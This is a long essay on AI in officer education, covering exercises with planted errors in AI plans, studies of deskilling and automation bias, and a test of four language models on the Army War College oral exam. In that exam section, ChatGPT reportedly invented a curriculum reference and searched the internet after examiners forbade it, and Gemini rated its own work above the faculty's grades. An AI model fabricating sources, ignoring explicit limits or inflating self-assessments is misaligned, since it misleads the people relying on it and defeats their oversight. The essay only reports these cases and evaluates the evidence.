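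In the second stage, students would have to use AI. The teacher would alter an AI-generated plan and give everyone the same version, so that luck with prompts didn't matter. The plan might count one bridging company twice and ignore enemy artillery within range of the far bank. It should also contain some sound advice that looks odd at first, such as a crossing site with worse roads but better cover. Students would question and improve the plan with an AI planner, then hand in the revised plan, the conversation and a short reason for each change. The teacher would compare their answers on each point with those from the first stage.

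| Student's first answer | AI plan | Student's final answer | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The student deferred to bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The student checked the plan, or ignored it |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The student learned from the plan, or copied it |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The student rejected good advice, or overlooked it |

Sometimes the student will overlook something the AI plan also left out, such as the artillery. The conversation would then show whether the student ever asked what was missing.

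In the third stage, the teacher would cut off the AI and announce that the enemy has destroyed the road to the crossing site. Each student would have half an hour to change the plan, then brief it alone to a teacher playing the commander. The teacher would ask where an estimate came from and what would make the student call off the crossing. This should separate students who learned from the AI plan from those who copied it, because the latter are less likely to know which other parts of the plan depend on that road.

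The exercise has some weaknesses. Students who expect planted errors will look harder than a tired staff would, so teachers should sometimes hand out a plan with none. The planted errors also have to be factual, because experienced officers could disagree about judgments such as the best place to cross. And a capable AI planner may find the double-counted bridging company if a student asks it to compare the plan with the division's order. That student deserves some credit for asking and more for then opening the order and counting the companies.

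## Does using AI weaken an officer's own thinking?

Lacey and his critics disagree about how a year of working with AI affects an officer's mind. In Small Wars Journal, Lacey defines critical thinking as questioning assumptions and says he believes AI helps officers do more of it. One of his students wrote that AI frees up time to think about the deeper meaning of the material. Devine and Graham reply in War on the Rocks that some students and teachers do benefit, but others "offload their thinking and their judgment". Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for using a tool to do less mental work oneself. A Modern War Institute essay supports the critics by citing the philosopher Mortimer Adler's view that people's minds change only through their own activity.

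An officer might write a better plan with AI and still be a worse planner without it, so both sides could be right. Testing whether AI has changed the officer's own thinking requires comparing how the officer works without it with how similar people who never had it work. Lacey's students only described their experience. Several recent experiments make this comparison, but with civilians, including pupils, undergraduates and programmers.

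### Never-skilling, mis-skilling and deskilling

Using AI can keep officers from developing a skill (never-skilling) or cause them to lose one (deskilling). Augier and Porchia describe a third harm, mis-skilling, a concept they take from medical education. It means learning to do something wrongly because AI reinforced the mistake.

Never-skilling is the main risk for a cadet, who is still learning to write, argue and read a map. A major could suffer both never-skilling and deskilling in the same year, by failing to learn to plan for a division and forgetting how to write a clear battalion order. For a colonel who has planned large operations for years, the risk is mainly deskilling, although strategy may be nearly as new to a colonel as division planning is to a major.

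Mis-skilling could happen at any rank. Suppose an AI planner usually leaves too little bridging equipment in reserve. A student who sees twenty of its plans and has never watched a crossing fail may come to think such a small reserve is normal. An experienced engineer would probably object to the plans, but a pilot with as much experience might not.

The Defence Horizon Journal's *Emerging Technologies And The Enduring Principles Of War In European Officer Education* compares neglected military skills, such as navigation, to the ear muscles that most people can no longer move. The comparison is memorable but is not evidence of deskilling, because people lost the use of those muscles over evolutionary time, while an officer's career lasts about thirty years.

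### The Harvard physics trial

Lacey relies heavily on a Harvard trial of AI tutors. He writes that, compared with students taught by professors, students with the tutors learned the material in half the time and retained twice as much "in later testing".

KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* supports only part of this. The study it describes involved fewer than 200 students in an introductory course in the autumn of 2023. Each student learned one topic in class and another in a dorm room with the tutor, in random order. They took a brief test before and after each session, and by that measure they learned more than twice as much with the tutor. They also took less time, though KQED doesn't say it was half the time.

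KQED mentions no later test either. A test at the end of a lesson measures what students have just learned, which they may forget by the following week. KQED's account draws on an interview with the tutor's developer, Gregory Kestin, and came out before any journal had published the trial, so the final paper may contain more. As KQED describes it, though, the trial doesn't support Lacey's claim about retention.

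The tutor also worked very differently from the chatbots that Lacey lets his students use without limits. Kestin's team at Harvard gave it the correct solutions and told it to keep its answers short, reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try the problem first. Someone supervised the sessions over Zoom. The team argues that unguided use of ChatGPT lets students finish assignments without thinking critically.

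The result is still impressive, because the tutor beat a well-designed class in which students solved problems together. It gives some support to Lacey's proposal that AI teach the basics for two hours a day. Kestin would use the tutor to introduce topics before class. Campaign planning is closer to an advanced homework problem than a basic one, and Kestin told KQED that the tutor seemed to help only with the basic ones.

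The evidence that AI can teach practical skills is weaker. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a 2026 review, pooled four small studies of simulated surgery with 268 participants. Experts rated AI-tutored participants slightly higher than those taught by human instructors, but the reviewers had little confidence in that result.

### Practice with the answers at hand

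The results look much worse when AI can do the exercise for the learner. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students. According to PsyPost, the school was in Turkey and the experiment took up four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms. Some students practised with plain GPT-4, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints, and some without AI.

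Practice grades were 48 percent higher with the plain chatbot than without AI, and 127 percent higher with the hints. When the researchers then took the AI away, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had AI. The hints largely prevented this loss, but students who had used them still did, at best, about as well as those who had practised alone. The practice grades greatly overstated how well both groups would do without AI.

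Two of the same researchers and a third colleague later ran a longer trial on chess. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, reports a sample of 216 chess club members with at least a year of training, about half of them 18 or younger. For three months, everyone received automatic tips at important moments in their games. One group could also ask for help whenever they liked, including the best next move.

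According to Knowledge at Wharton, players who got only the automatic tips improved by 64 percent, while those who could also request help improved by 30 percent. The gap remained weeks after training ended. The second group asked rarely at first, but by the end was requesting the best move every three or four moves. Both groups had AI, so the trial can't show whether either did better than players who trained without it.

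This trial casts doubt on Lacey's argument that officers can protect themselves because they know AI's faults. The players told the researchers they knew that asking too often would hurt their chess, but they kept asking, and so did strong players. Those who played for enjoyment asked somewhat less.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that people did worse on their own after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI use. It reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults in total. The best-controlled one gave some participants GPT-5, already loaded with the solutions, for 11 fraction problems, and then removed it without warning for the last three. The AI group solved 71 percent of those three, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 77 percent. In a smaller experiment on reading comprehension, the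 AI group scored 76 percent and skipped 8 percent of the final questions, while the others scored 89 percent and skipped 1 percent.

An earlier fractions experiment produced a bigger gap, 57 percent against 74, but that comparison was less fair. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three practice problems, and AI would have helped weaker participants reach three.

How people used AI seemed to matter a great deal. In the better fractions experiment, participants who mostly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76 percent, almost the same as the group without AI. The few who had AI and ignored it solved 89 percent. But the participants chose how to use the AI, so the more determined people may have been the ones who asked for hints or ignored it. The groups had done about equally well on a pretest,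 but it had only three easy problems.

These participants also had little reason to persist, since their pay didn't depend on their answers, while a major whose plan a general is about to question has a very good reason to. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so nobody knows whether the loss lasted until the next day.

### Professionals learning something new

Staff college students are usually professionals learning an unfamiliar part of their job. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people in a similar position. They had 52 software developers learn a programming library that none of them had used. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience. Half the developers were given an AI assistant running on GPT-4o. All had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks as fast as they could, and then took a quiz without AI.

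The developers with AI scored 17 percent lower on the quiz and didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. The quiz covered concepts, reading code and finding errors, all of which a person needs to check an AI's work. Shen did the study as an Anthropic fellow and Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, so the finding runs against the company's interests.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. In three patterns, including one in which developers generated code and then worked to understand it, average scores ranged from 65 to 86 percent. In the other three, which included delegating the whole task, they ranged from 24 to 39 percent. The six patterns covered only 26 people, so each average comes from a handful of developers, and the better learners may have been more curious to begin with. The result still matters for the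 Marine Corps trial, because officers there turned to the language model most readily outside their own specialty, where they had the most to learn and could therefore miss the most.

Lacey points out that war college students are about 40, which seems to imply that the worry applies only to younger people. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) studied 124 people who were also 40 on average, all with degrees. They solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in the right order. During the middle part of the study, two of the three groups could give up points for hints, and one of these groups had to give up nearly twice as many points per hint as the other.

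People without hints improved most, by 1.95 correct objects a minute, compared with 1.66 for those with expensive hints and 1.32 for those with cheap hints. Chance could easily explain differences of this size. By the end, all three groups were equally accurate, but the group with cheap hints took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than the group without hints.

Wu and colleagues' more useful finding is that, after allowing for ability and effort, the share of time people spent working alone before asking for a hint predicted how much they improved, while the number of hints they bought did not. This doesn't prove that waiting helps, because people who like puzzles may both work longer alone and learn faster. Even so, teachers could reasonably try having students attempt a problem before they consult the AI.

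### Doctors after the AI is switched off

All those experiments concern learning. The best evidence on losing an established skill comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they used AI on some patients but not others, and found adenomas in 22.4 percent of the procedures done without it.

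That drop of about a fifth would matter to patients. But the researchers compared two periods without a control group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of it. The reviewers found no other study that directly measured whether clinicians lose skill after using AI.

A Norwegian trial has since given a more reassuring result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of procedures before using AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards.

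The experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth were 7 percent lower at the end than at the start, with a margin of error from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. This estimate was adjusted for which doctor did each procedure, but not for differences between patients. The range includes a modest loss but not one as large as the Polish study's estimate of 31 percent, although the two studies counted different growths and the Polish estimate was adjusted for more factors.

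The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. The same adjustment removed most of the remaining gain. So the AI helped them while they were using it, but they apparently learned nothing from it. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the final phase, which makes a small lasting effect hard to detect.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference between the two countries. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did their unassisted procedures, while the Norwegians had stopped. If that is right, doctors grow less watchful while they have AI and recover once it is gone. A college could then restore a colonel's skills with some practice, but a headquarters whose network failed on the first night of a war might not have time for that.

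### Why some learners gained and others lost

Using AI doesn't always make people learn less, even when the chatbot has no guardrails. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use any AI they liked. Those students scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and they were still 5.1 points ahead a week later.

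Contractor and Reyes also compared their result with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. On average, AI improved learning by 0.18 standard deviations, which would be between four and five points on the Middlebury test. The losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for the learner, as in Turkey, and the gains often came from designs that used it as a coach. Microsoft, which sells AI to schools, similarly warns in *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) that general-purpose chatbots can harm critical thinking if teachers provide no structure.

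The Middlebury students had an ordinary chatbot and still learned more, probably because of how they used it. More than half asked it to explain concepts. Students with AI spent 12 percent less time writing and 10 percent more time reading and searching for information. They offloaded some of the drafting but still did the reading and searching that prepared them for a test of facts and concepts. The Turkish students had offloaded the problem-solving they needed to practice.

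By this reasoning, a major loses little by letting AI format the briefing slides, but learns less by letting it choose the plan's assumptions. Lacey's students had AI summarise their reading and may have lost more than they gained, unless they used the extra time to argue about the material.

Such gains are less certain to last. Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT acts as a “cognitive crutch” that weakens memory, new research suggests*, reports an experiment in which people who studied with ChatGPT remembered less of the material weeks later. Among the Middlebury students, those who mainly had AI explain things kept their test gains, while those who had it write for them produced slightly better essays at first but lost the advantage once they had to write alone. Stronger students tended to gain more than weaker ones.

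Expecting a test may also change how people use AI. The Middlebury students knew they would have to show what they had learned, and could win money for correct answers. Liu and colleagues' participants had nothing at stake and no warning that they would lose access to the AI. Neither team varied whether participants expected a test, so the effect of that expectation is a guess. If it does matter, colleges have another reason to announce their AI-free checkpoints early.

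*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) offers some support from competitive programming. It tracks 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice site that doesn't enforce any limit on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more like AI-assisted work improved more slowly, unless they were linked to the rosters of two elite contests. Among newer users who reached one of those contests, those who shifted more towards that style of practice tended to do better without AI. The most likely explanation is that qualifying rounds screened out people who had let AI do their practice for them. Such tests can therefore identify people who have learned, but they may not help anyone learn more.

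### From individual learners to planning teams

The evidence applies best to a major learning to plan for a division. The developers and the puzzle solvers were educated adults, and even strong chess players asked for too much help, so neither age nor ability seems to protect people who are learning something new. For a colonel using skills built up over twenty years, the results from the Norwegian doctors are somewhat encouraging. But finding growths on a screen is a very different skill from judging a campaign plan, and either might fade faster.

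Planners also get far less practice than the Norwegian doctors, who aimed for at least 100 procedures in each phase. The Marine staff college held five planning exercises in a year. If AI does a student's mission analysis in three of them, the student practises it only twice. The students in Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments also saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. A major rarely finds out whether a plan would have worked, and so may learn less than those students, with or without AI.

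Mis-skilling is even harder to judge from these experiments. The Harvard tutor and the assistant in Liu and colleagues' study had the correct solutions, and the hints in Wu and colleagues' study were always right. An AI planner has no set of correct answers to work from, so officers could learn bad habits from it that these participants could not have learned from their AI help.

Officers plan in groups, whereas most of these people worked alone. Working in a group may protect officers' thinking, because an officer who has borrowed an argument from AI has to defend it to colleagues. In the Marine Corps trial, students often asked each other instead of the model. But in a group, one person can also use the AI while the rest watch, and instructors can't tell from the finished plan who understood it. To find out whether its officers can still think for themselves, a college would have to test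 them individually.

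## Does education change how far people defer to machine advice?

An officer who plans well alone may still defer when a machine disagrees. Schools can help only if teaching changes how people respond to advice, and few researchers have tested whether it does. The closest test compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with young civilians. The cadets followed an AI's wrong advice less than half as often, but it is much less clear that their education was the reason.

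### Cadets, civilians and aircraft

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested cadets from a compulsory international relations course. The course director emailed 529 of them, offering a tiny number of bonus points, and 236 completed the survey, typically in 12 minutes. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with civilians who had taken the same test in 2022, as part of the survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries that Horowitz and Kahn described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). The comparison included only the 702 civilians who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

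Participants had to use the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to judge whether it was friendly or hostile. They first did five untimed practice rounds and learned after each whether they were right. They then did ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a limit of seven or ten seconds. In the five easier timed rounds, they could still see enough to work out the answer.

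In most rounds, after the participant gave a first answer, a "team member" recommended one of the two answers, and the participant could then switch. The survey described this team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Kahn and colleagues found that in the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched from a right answer to a wrong one 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for civilians.

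### Two error rates from the same rounds

Kahn and colleagues also report rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. Both pairs of figures measure the same mistake, but the first pair is a percentage of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the second only of those in which the advice was wrong.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
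| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of wrong-advice rounds, if these were half | about 8% | about 18% |
| Published rate for wrong-advice rounds, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI changes little. The margins of error, 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for civilians, do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

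Teachers should prefer the higher pair, because the lower pair would fall if the AI gave wrong advice less often, even if the students were no better at judging its advice.

Even the higher pair of figures understates the gap between cadets and civilians in one respect, because people who had already misidentified an aircraft had no right answer to give up. Cadets were right in 77 percent of practice rounds and civilians in 52 percent. If they were right about as often in the easier rounds, cadets gave up a right answer about one time in ten when the AI contradicted it, and civilians about one time in three.

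### Did West Point's teaching make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training in warfighting, high-stakes decisions and AI made them less prone to this mistake, but say they can't prove it. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) omits that caution. Horowitz told the publication that the result suggests training "could be effective", and that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military.

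The practice scores suggest a simpler explanation. Each question had only two possible answers, so the average civilian's score of 52 percent was barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking the advice of a team member who might know the answer. Many of the civilians' mistakes may therefore have been sensible decisions by people who couldn't do the task, while the cadets could more often see for themselves that the advice was wrong.

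The adjusted rates allow for practice scores, but five rounds are a poor measure of skill. If every civilian had guessed, the standard deviation of their scores would have been about 22 percentage points, and the actual figure was 25. Since the scores mostly reflect luck, adjusting for them can't remove much of the difference in skill.

Among all 9,000 adults in the earlier survey, more skilled people did seem to defer less to AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who got every practice round right switched answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

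Experience also helped people resist wrong advice in tutoring, though not by much. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and laypeople made tutoring decisions with AI suggestions. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and the laypeople 75.5 percent. Without AI suggestions, the two groups did not differ significantly on these questions, so the tutors' experience apparently helped them more in resisting the AI's wrong labels than in answering on their own.

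In the adjusted comparison, background in AI did not predict these mistakes, and the gap between cadets and civilians remained after Kahn and colleagues allowed for it. If AI education had protected the cadets, one might expect people who knew more about AI to make fewer mistakes. But the measure of background is crude. It combines a two-question quiz with items such as whether a person can program or has used a translation site, and it doesn't capture practice making decisions under pressure. West Point's teaching could have worked in some way that the measure misses, but the result gives little support to lessons about how AI works.

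The two groups also differed in ways that had nothing to do with teaching. West Point had selected its cadets, while the civilians came from nine countries, and the adjustment doesn't account for nationality. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap between the surveys doesn't matter because identifying aircraft has not become easier and most people still know little about AI. Their argument is more convincing about the task than about attitudes to advice, because ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and a student who has since caught a chatbot inventing a source may treat a machine's recommendation differently.

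The most serious gap is that the experiment included no untrained cadets. West Point could fill it by testing cadets in their first week and again before graduation, with new aircraft each time. West Point would still have to account for what the cadets learned about AI elsewhere in those years. Even a clear improvement wouldn't show that a year at staff college would help majors in the same way.

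The results also don't show whether the cadets were wary of machines in particular or reluctant to change their minds in general. They switched about as often for a human analyst (6.1 percent of the time) as for an AI (6.5 percent), and less often than civilians in every condition. The article's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as those in its text, without explaining why, so the comparisons are more reliable than the exact percentages.

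The cadets' response to the description of the adviser is the best evidence that they were using judgment. They switched 8.5 percent of the time when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when told that it was still in testing. The civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 percent. The description didn't help anyone in this experiment because the advice was right or wrong by chance, but planners should ask how well a tool has been tested.

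The cadets' average score for trust in AI was slightly higher than the civilians', and more of them found AI exciting, but they were less inclined to believe that it is more accurate than people. If a course aimed to lower trust scores, the cadets would have appeared to need it more than the civilians.

### Did the cadets reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues report nearly the same rate of algorithm aversion among cadets (44.4 percent) and civilians (45.1 percent). They conclude that whatever made cadets better at resisting wrong advice did not make them more willing to take correct advice. The figures probably don't measure aversion, but if they did, this conclusion would be a serious warning for a military college.

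The researchers define following advice as switching to match it, which is a problem when the person and the AI already agree. If a cadet correctly identifies an aircraft as hostile, the AI agrees, and the cadet keeps the answer, a count based on switching alone would record a rejection of correct advice.

The article says the analysis covered only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, which would avoid this problem, but the totals suggest that it also included rounds in which the AI agreed. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and 44 percent of rounds came with AI advice, so 236 cadets should have had about 519 easier rounds with advice. The article reports 516. For civilians, the same calculation gives about 1,580, and the article reports 1,592. With two possible answers and advice that is right half the time, the AI would contradict the first answer in only about half of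 these rounds, however skilled the participant was.

The number of supposed rejections is further evidence that cadets probably agreed with the AI in most of the rounds counted as aversion. The AI gave cadets correct advice in about 258 rounds, and the article counts 229 of those as aversion. For all 229 to be real rejections, the cadets' first answers would have to have been wrong in nearly nine out of ten of those rounds. They had been right in 77 percent of practice rounds, so they more likely gave about 60 wrong first answers.

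The published totals aren't precise enough to show how often the cadets accepted the AI's useful corrections. They accepted about half if the AI was right in 50 percent of their rounds, but only about a quarter if it was right in 47 percent. Kahn and colleagues could find the true rate by recounting only the rounds in which the AI disagreed with the cadets, as *Adjust for Trust* (2025) did in its experiments. They acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer, but the rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadets are a bigger problem than either.

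Until someone does that recount, there is no good support for the claim that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, or for the claim that education reduces one error without affecting the other. The experiment shows that cadets resisted wrong advice better than these civilians, but not whether that resistance also led them to refuse help they needed.

### A little knowledge of AI

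Some students get only two to four hours of teaching on AI, and the survey of 9,000 adults raises the possibility that knowing a little about AI makes people defer to it more than knowing nothing does.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to avoid it, those who knew a little to be overconfident in it, and those who knew a lot to judge it better. They scored each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience on a scale from 0 to 1. Their model predicts that people switch their answers after AI advice 20 percent of the time at the bottom of the scale, 25 percent in the middle and 16 percent at the top. They see this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own understanding.

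This measure counts every switch, including those from a wrong answer to a right one, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more automation bias. The curve is also uncertain at the highest scores. Based on the published coefficients, the 16 percent is the model's prediction for a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. At 0.9, roughly the highest score anyone reached, the curve gives about 19 percent, close to the rate for people with the lowest scores.

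It is also unclear how much knowledge counts as a little. The fitted curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, while the raw averages peak at about 0.2. The average cadet later scored 0.41 on a slightly revised scale, and the average young civilian 0.25. The fitted curve implies that the cadets should have switched a little more often than the civilians, but they switched about half as often. The raw averages put the cadets already past the peak, as Kahn and colleagues assume. The peak is too uncertain for a college to use the curve to decide how many hours its students need.

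Horowitz and Kahn found a more encouraging result among people who did badly in practice. When those with little AI background followed the AI's advice to switch, about half of their switches corrected a mistake rather than creating one. Among those with the most AI background, nearly 70 percent did. This is closer to what a teacher wants because it concerns which advice people followed, not just how much. But people with more AI background probably differed in other ways too, and nobody had assigned them a course.

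The survey doesn't show that a two-hour course is worse than none, because it compared different people at one time and didn't test anyone before and after teaching. In 2022, moderate experience with AI might have meant some programming and knowing that a translation site uses AI. Majors who already use language models at work probably know at least a little before they take a short course. The course might still make them more confident without making them more accurate, and the teacher would have to test them to find out.

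People who learn more about AI don't necessarily become more selective about trusting it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people did an exercise in which they acted as a language model being trained, while 133 others did a different activity. Afterwards, the first group rated their own AI literacy higher than the second group did, at 55.2 points against 51.4. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts, from 5.13 to 4.70 in the first group and from 4.91 to 4.54 in the second, possibly because both activities discussed AI's limits.

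A course of two to four hours should probably spend less time on how AI works and more on AI recommendations in the students' own field. Students could judge ten recommendations at the start and ten different ones at the end, some right and some wrong, and then see which they had misjudged. A logistics officer might learn more from failing to spot an impossible fuel estimate than from an hour on neural networks. This approach hasn't been tested in a staff college either, but the teacher would find out whether it worked.

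### Israeli personnel and strike recommendations

In the largest military experiments, people were too reluctant to accept AI advice, according to the researchers. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI system that recommends targets and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Their paper, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" in its abstract, which Schneier on Security reprints in *AI for Military Support* (2026).

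In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system. The gap was largest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants got more detailed information. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no automation bias. He criticises legal scholars for assuming that people will rubber-stamp a machine's targets, an assumption so common that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence.

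These results are a useful corrective, especially since the participants were military personnel. But a preference for human sources doesn't show that people judge the machine's advice well. Suppose an AI system and a group of human analysts each propose 100 strikes, and 50 in each set are lawful. If people approve 70 of the analysts' proposals and 60 of the AI's, the comparison would show aversion to the AI. Yet they would still have approved at least 10 of its unlawful strikes, which should worry a commander.

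The same caution applies to the extra detail. Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky write that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation as well as less aversion. In other settings, explanations have made people more likely to follow advice but no better at telling good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that was right three times in four. With the richest display, they followed more of its right advice than with the plainest (77.4 percent against 67.8) but overrode less of its wrong advice (35.4 percent against 43.8).

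The people with the richer display made the right choice more often overall, about 67 percent of the time compared with 62 percent, because the AI was usually right. They would have done worse with an AI that was usually wrong. An instructor who teaches students to ask an AI planner for its reasons should also have them check those reasons against the order or the map.

The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments suggesting that people may not even consider a decision aid's advice, although most researchers assume they do. Participants made decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations while researchers observed them. Similarly, many students in the Marine Corps trial ignored their software. If people never considered the advice, it is hard to say they distrusted it.

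Woessner's students at the Army War College deferred to AI in debates, while the Israeli personnel were wary of an AI that proposed strikes. Both accounts could be right, since a mistake in a seminar does a student little harm but a mistaken strike kills people. The same officer might accept an AI's summary of an enemy's aims but question its target list. If so, campaign plans pose a problem, because they consist mostly of summaries and estimates that look harmless individually. Teaching officers to be careful with targets might do little to make them question the assumptions behind those targets.

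### Practising objections

Teachers could also have students practise a method of questioning the AI. One researcher tested three methods on 156 people who analysed intelligence with AI support. Some challenged the AI's answer with adversarial questions, some thought up alternative scenarios, some used aids for reasoning about probability, and a control group did none of these. Adversarial questioning worked best, raising decision accuracy by 13 percentage points over the control group, and it helped most when the material was ambiguous.

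Accuracy is a better measure here than trust or the number of objections. But if the AI was usually wrong, even people who objected to everything would have become more accurate. The groups averaged only about 39 people, and the gain was remarkably large, at 1.3 standard deviations. Colleges should repeat the trial with planners before making adversarial questioning standard, though they lose little by trying it.

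Some independent evidence supports the idea. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people rely on automation less blindly when a system's design makes them examine its output critically and verify it themselves. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can have the opposite effect, especially on people who know little about AI. Woessner's classroom critiques of AI answers are similar to adversarial questioning.

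For the river crossing, a student might ask what would make the recommended site the wrong one, which document gives the number of bridging units, and what the enemy could do in the first hour to stop the crossing. The student would then look up the answers in sources other than the AI's reply. These questions would probably expose a false figure sooner than a missing threat. The West Point experiment doesn't help with missing threats, because participants who received no advice could not change their first answer.

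All of this evidence also comes from people working under much less strain than a wartime staff. Army psychologist Michael Hay writes for the Modern War Institute that nobody yet knows how much automation bias units will show under combat stress. He wants the Army to find out in its training centres and its schools' wargames by varying fatigue, stress and tempo, and by testing whether soldiers respond differently to confidence scores, ranked lists and colour codes. Staff colleges could start with the exercises they already run. In a wargame, half the staff groups could use adversarial questioning while the other half worked as usual, with all of them receiving the same mixture of sound and faulty recommendations. The faculty could then count how many of each kind the students accepted early on the first day and again late on the third, when everyone is tired.

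## How good is the machine's advice, and when does overruling it pay?

How often an officer should reject an AI tool's advice depends on how often the advice is wrong, and nobody has a good estimate of that for campaign planning. The best public evidence comes from an oral examination, a few wargames, some Air Force experiments and a test of written mission analyses. Much of it concerns models that have since been replaced.

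### Four models take the war college's examination

The US Army War College gives its resident students an oral exam when they finish their core courses. Teachers who have not taught the student pick three questions from a list of twelve that students see in advance. The student answers each for about five minutes and then takes ten minutes of follow-up questions. The examiners grade strategic thinking, communication and the use of ideas from different courses. A student needs at least a B in each to pass.

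In February and March 2026, three faculty panels gave ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 the same examination, using the products' voice modes. Kevin Boyce, John Nagl and Kristan Wheaton, who ran the test for the US Army War College, report that all four passed without having the college's readings. On a scale where an A-plus is 4.333, Claude averaged 3.98, ChatGPT and Grok 3.38, and Gemini 3.28. Claude usually set out a framework before answering, and with one panel it spoke for nine or ten minutes at a time. The other models typically finished in under a minute.

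ChatGPT passed overall but received a failing mark in at least one category. Its lowest category grade was 2.67, a B-minus, and a student whose panel settled on that grade in any category would have to retake the examination.

The models also made mistakes that a busy officer could miss. ChatGPT invented a reference to the college's curriculum, which it had never seen, and searched the internet after the examiners told it not to. It also described an outdated Pentagon process as current. Gemini confused the Army's operating concept with the joint one. Gemini gave its own work two As and an A-minus, while the faculty gave it two Bs and a B-plus, so asking a tool to rate its own work may not reveal much.

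All four models got worse as the examination went on. Gemini's answers became repetitive by the third question and its voice became garbled, and after about 20 minutes Grok was speaking in clipped lists. War Room (2026), the college's online journal, attributes the decline to computing limits. Some of it may be specific to voice mode, so an officer who types questions might not see that part.

The test was small, with eight teachers who volunteered as examiners and knew they were examining AI. They graded no students alongside it, so the six who rated the models as average or better compared with graduating students were relying on memory. One examiner gave the models grades in the A range but in a later survey predicted grades from below average to failing.

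Boyce and colleagues also treated each category grade as independent evidence when they tested whether Claude's lead was due to chance. An examiner who likes an answer will probably grade it well in all three categories, so the 57 grades in their table amount to fewer than 57 independent observations. Claude's lead is probably still not due to chance, because even with only five independent grades per model, a gap of 0.6 would be about three times its standard error. But the test can't rule out that examiners preferred Claude's answers just because they were long and orderly.

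Models released since then include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.6. A speaker on the college's podcast said in July that AI had gone from a "mediocre staff officer" to a good one in about two years, though it would still make mistakes. The examination supports that claim on knowledge and fluency. It can't show how often the models' advice is right, because nobody had to carry out anything they proposed.

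### Wargames, written briefs and strike plans

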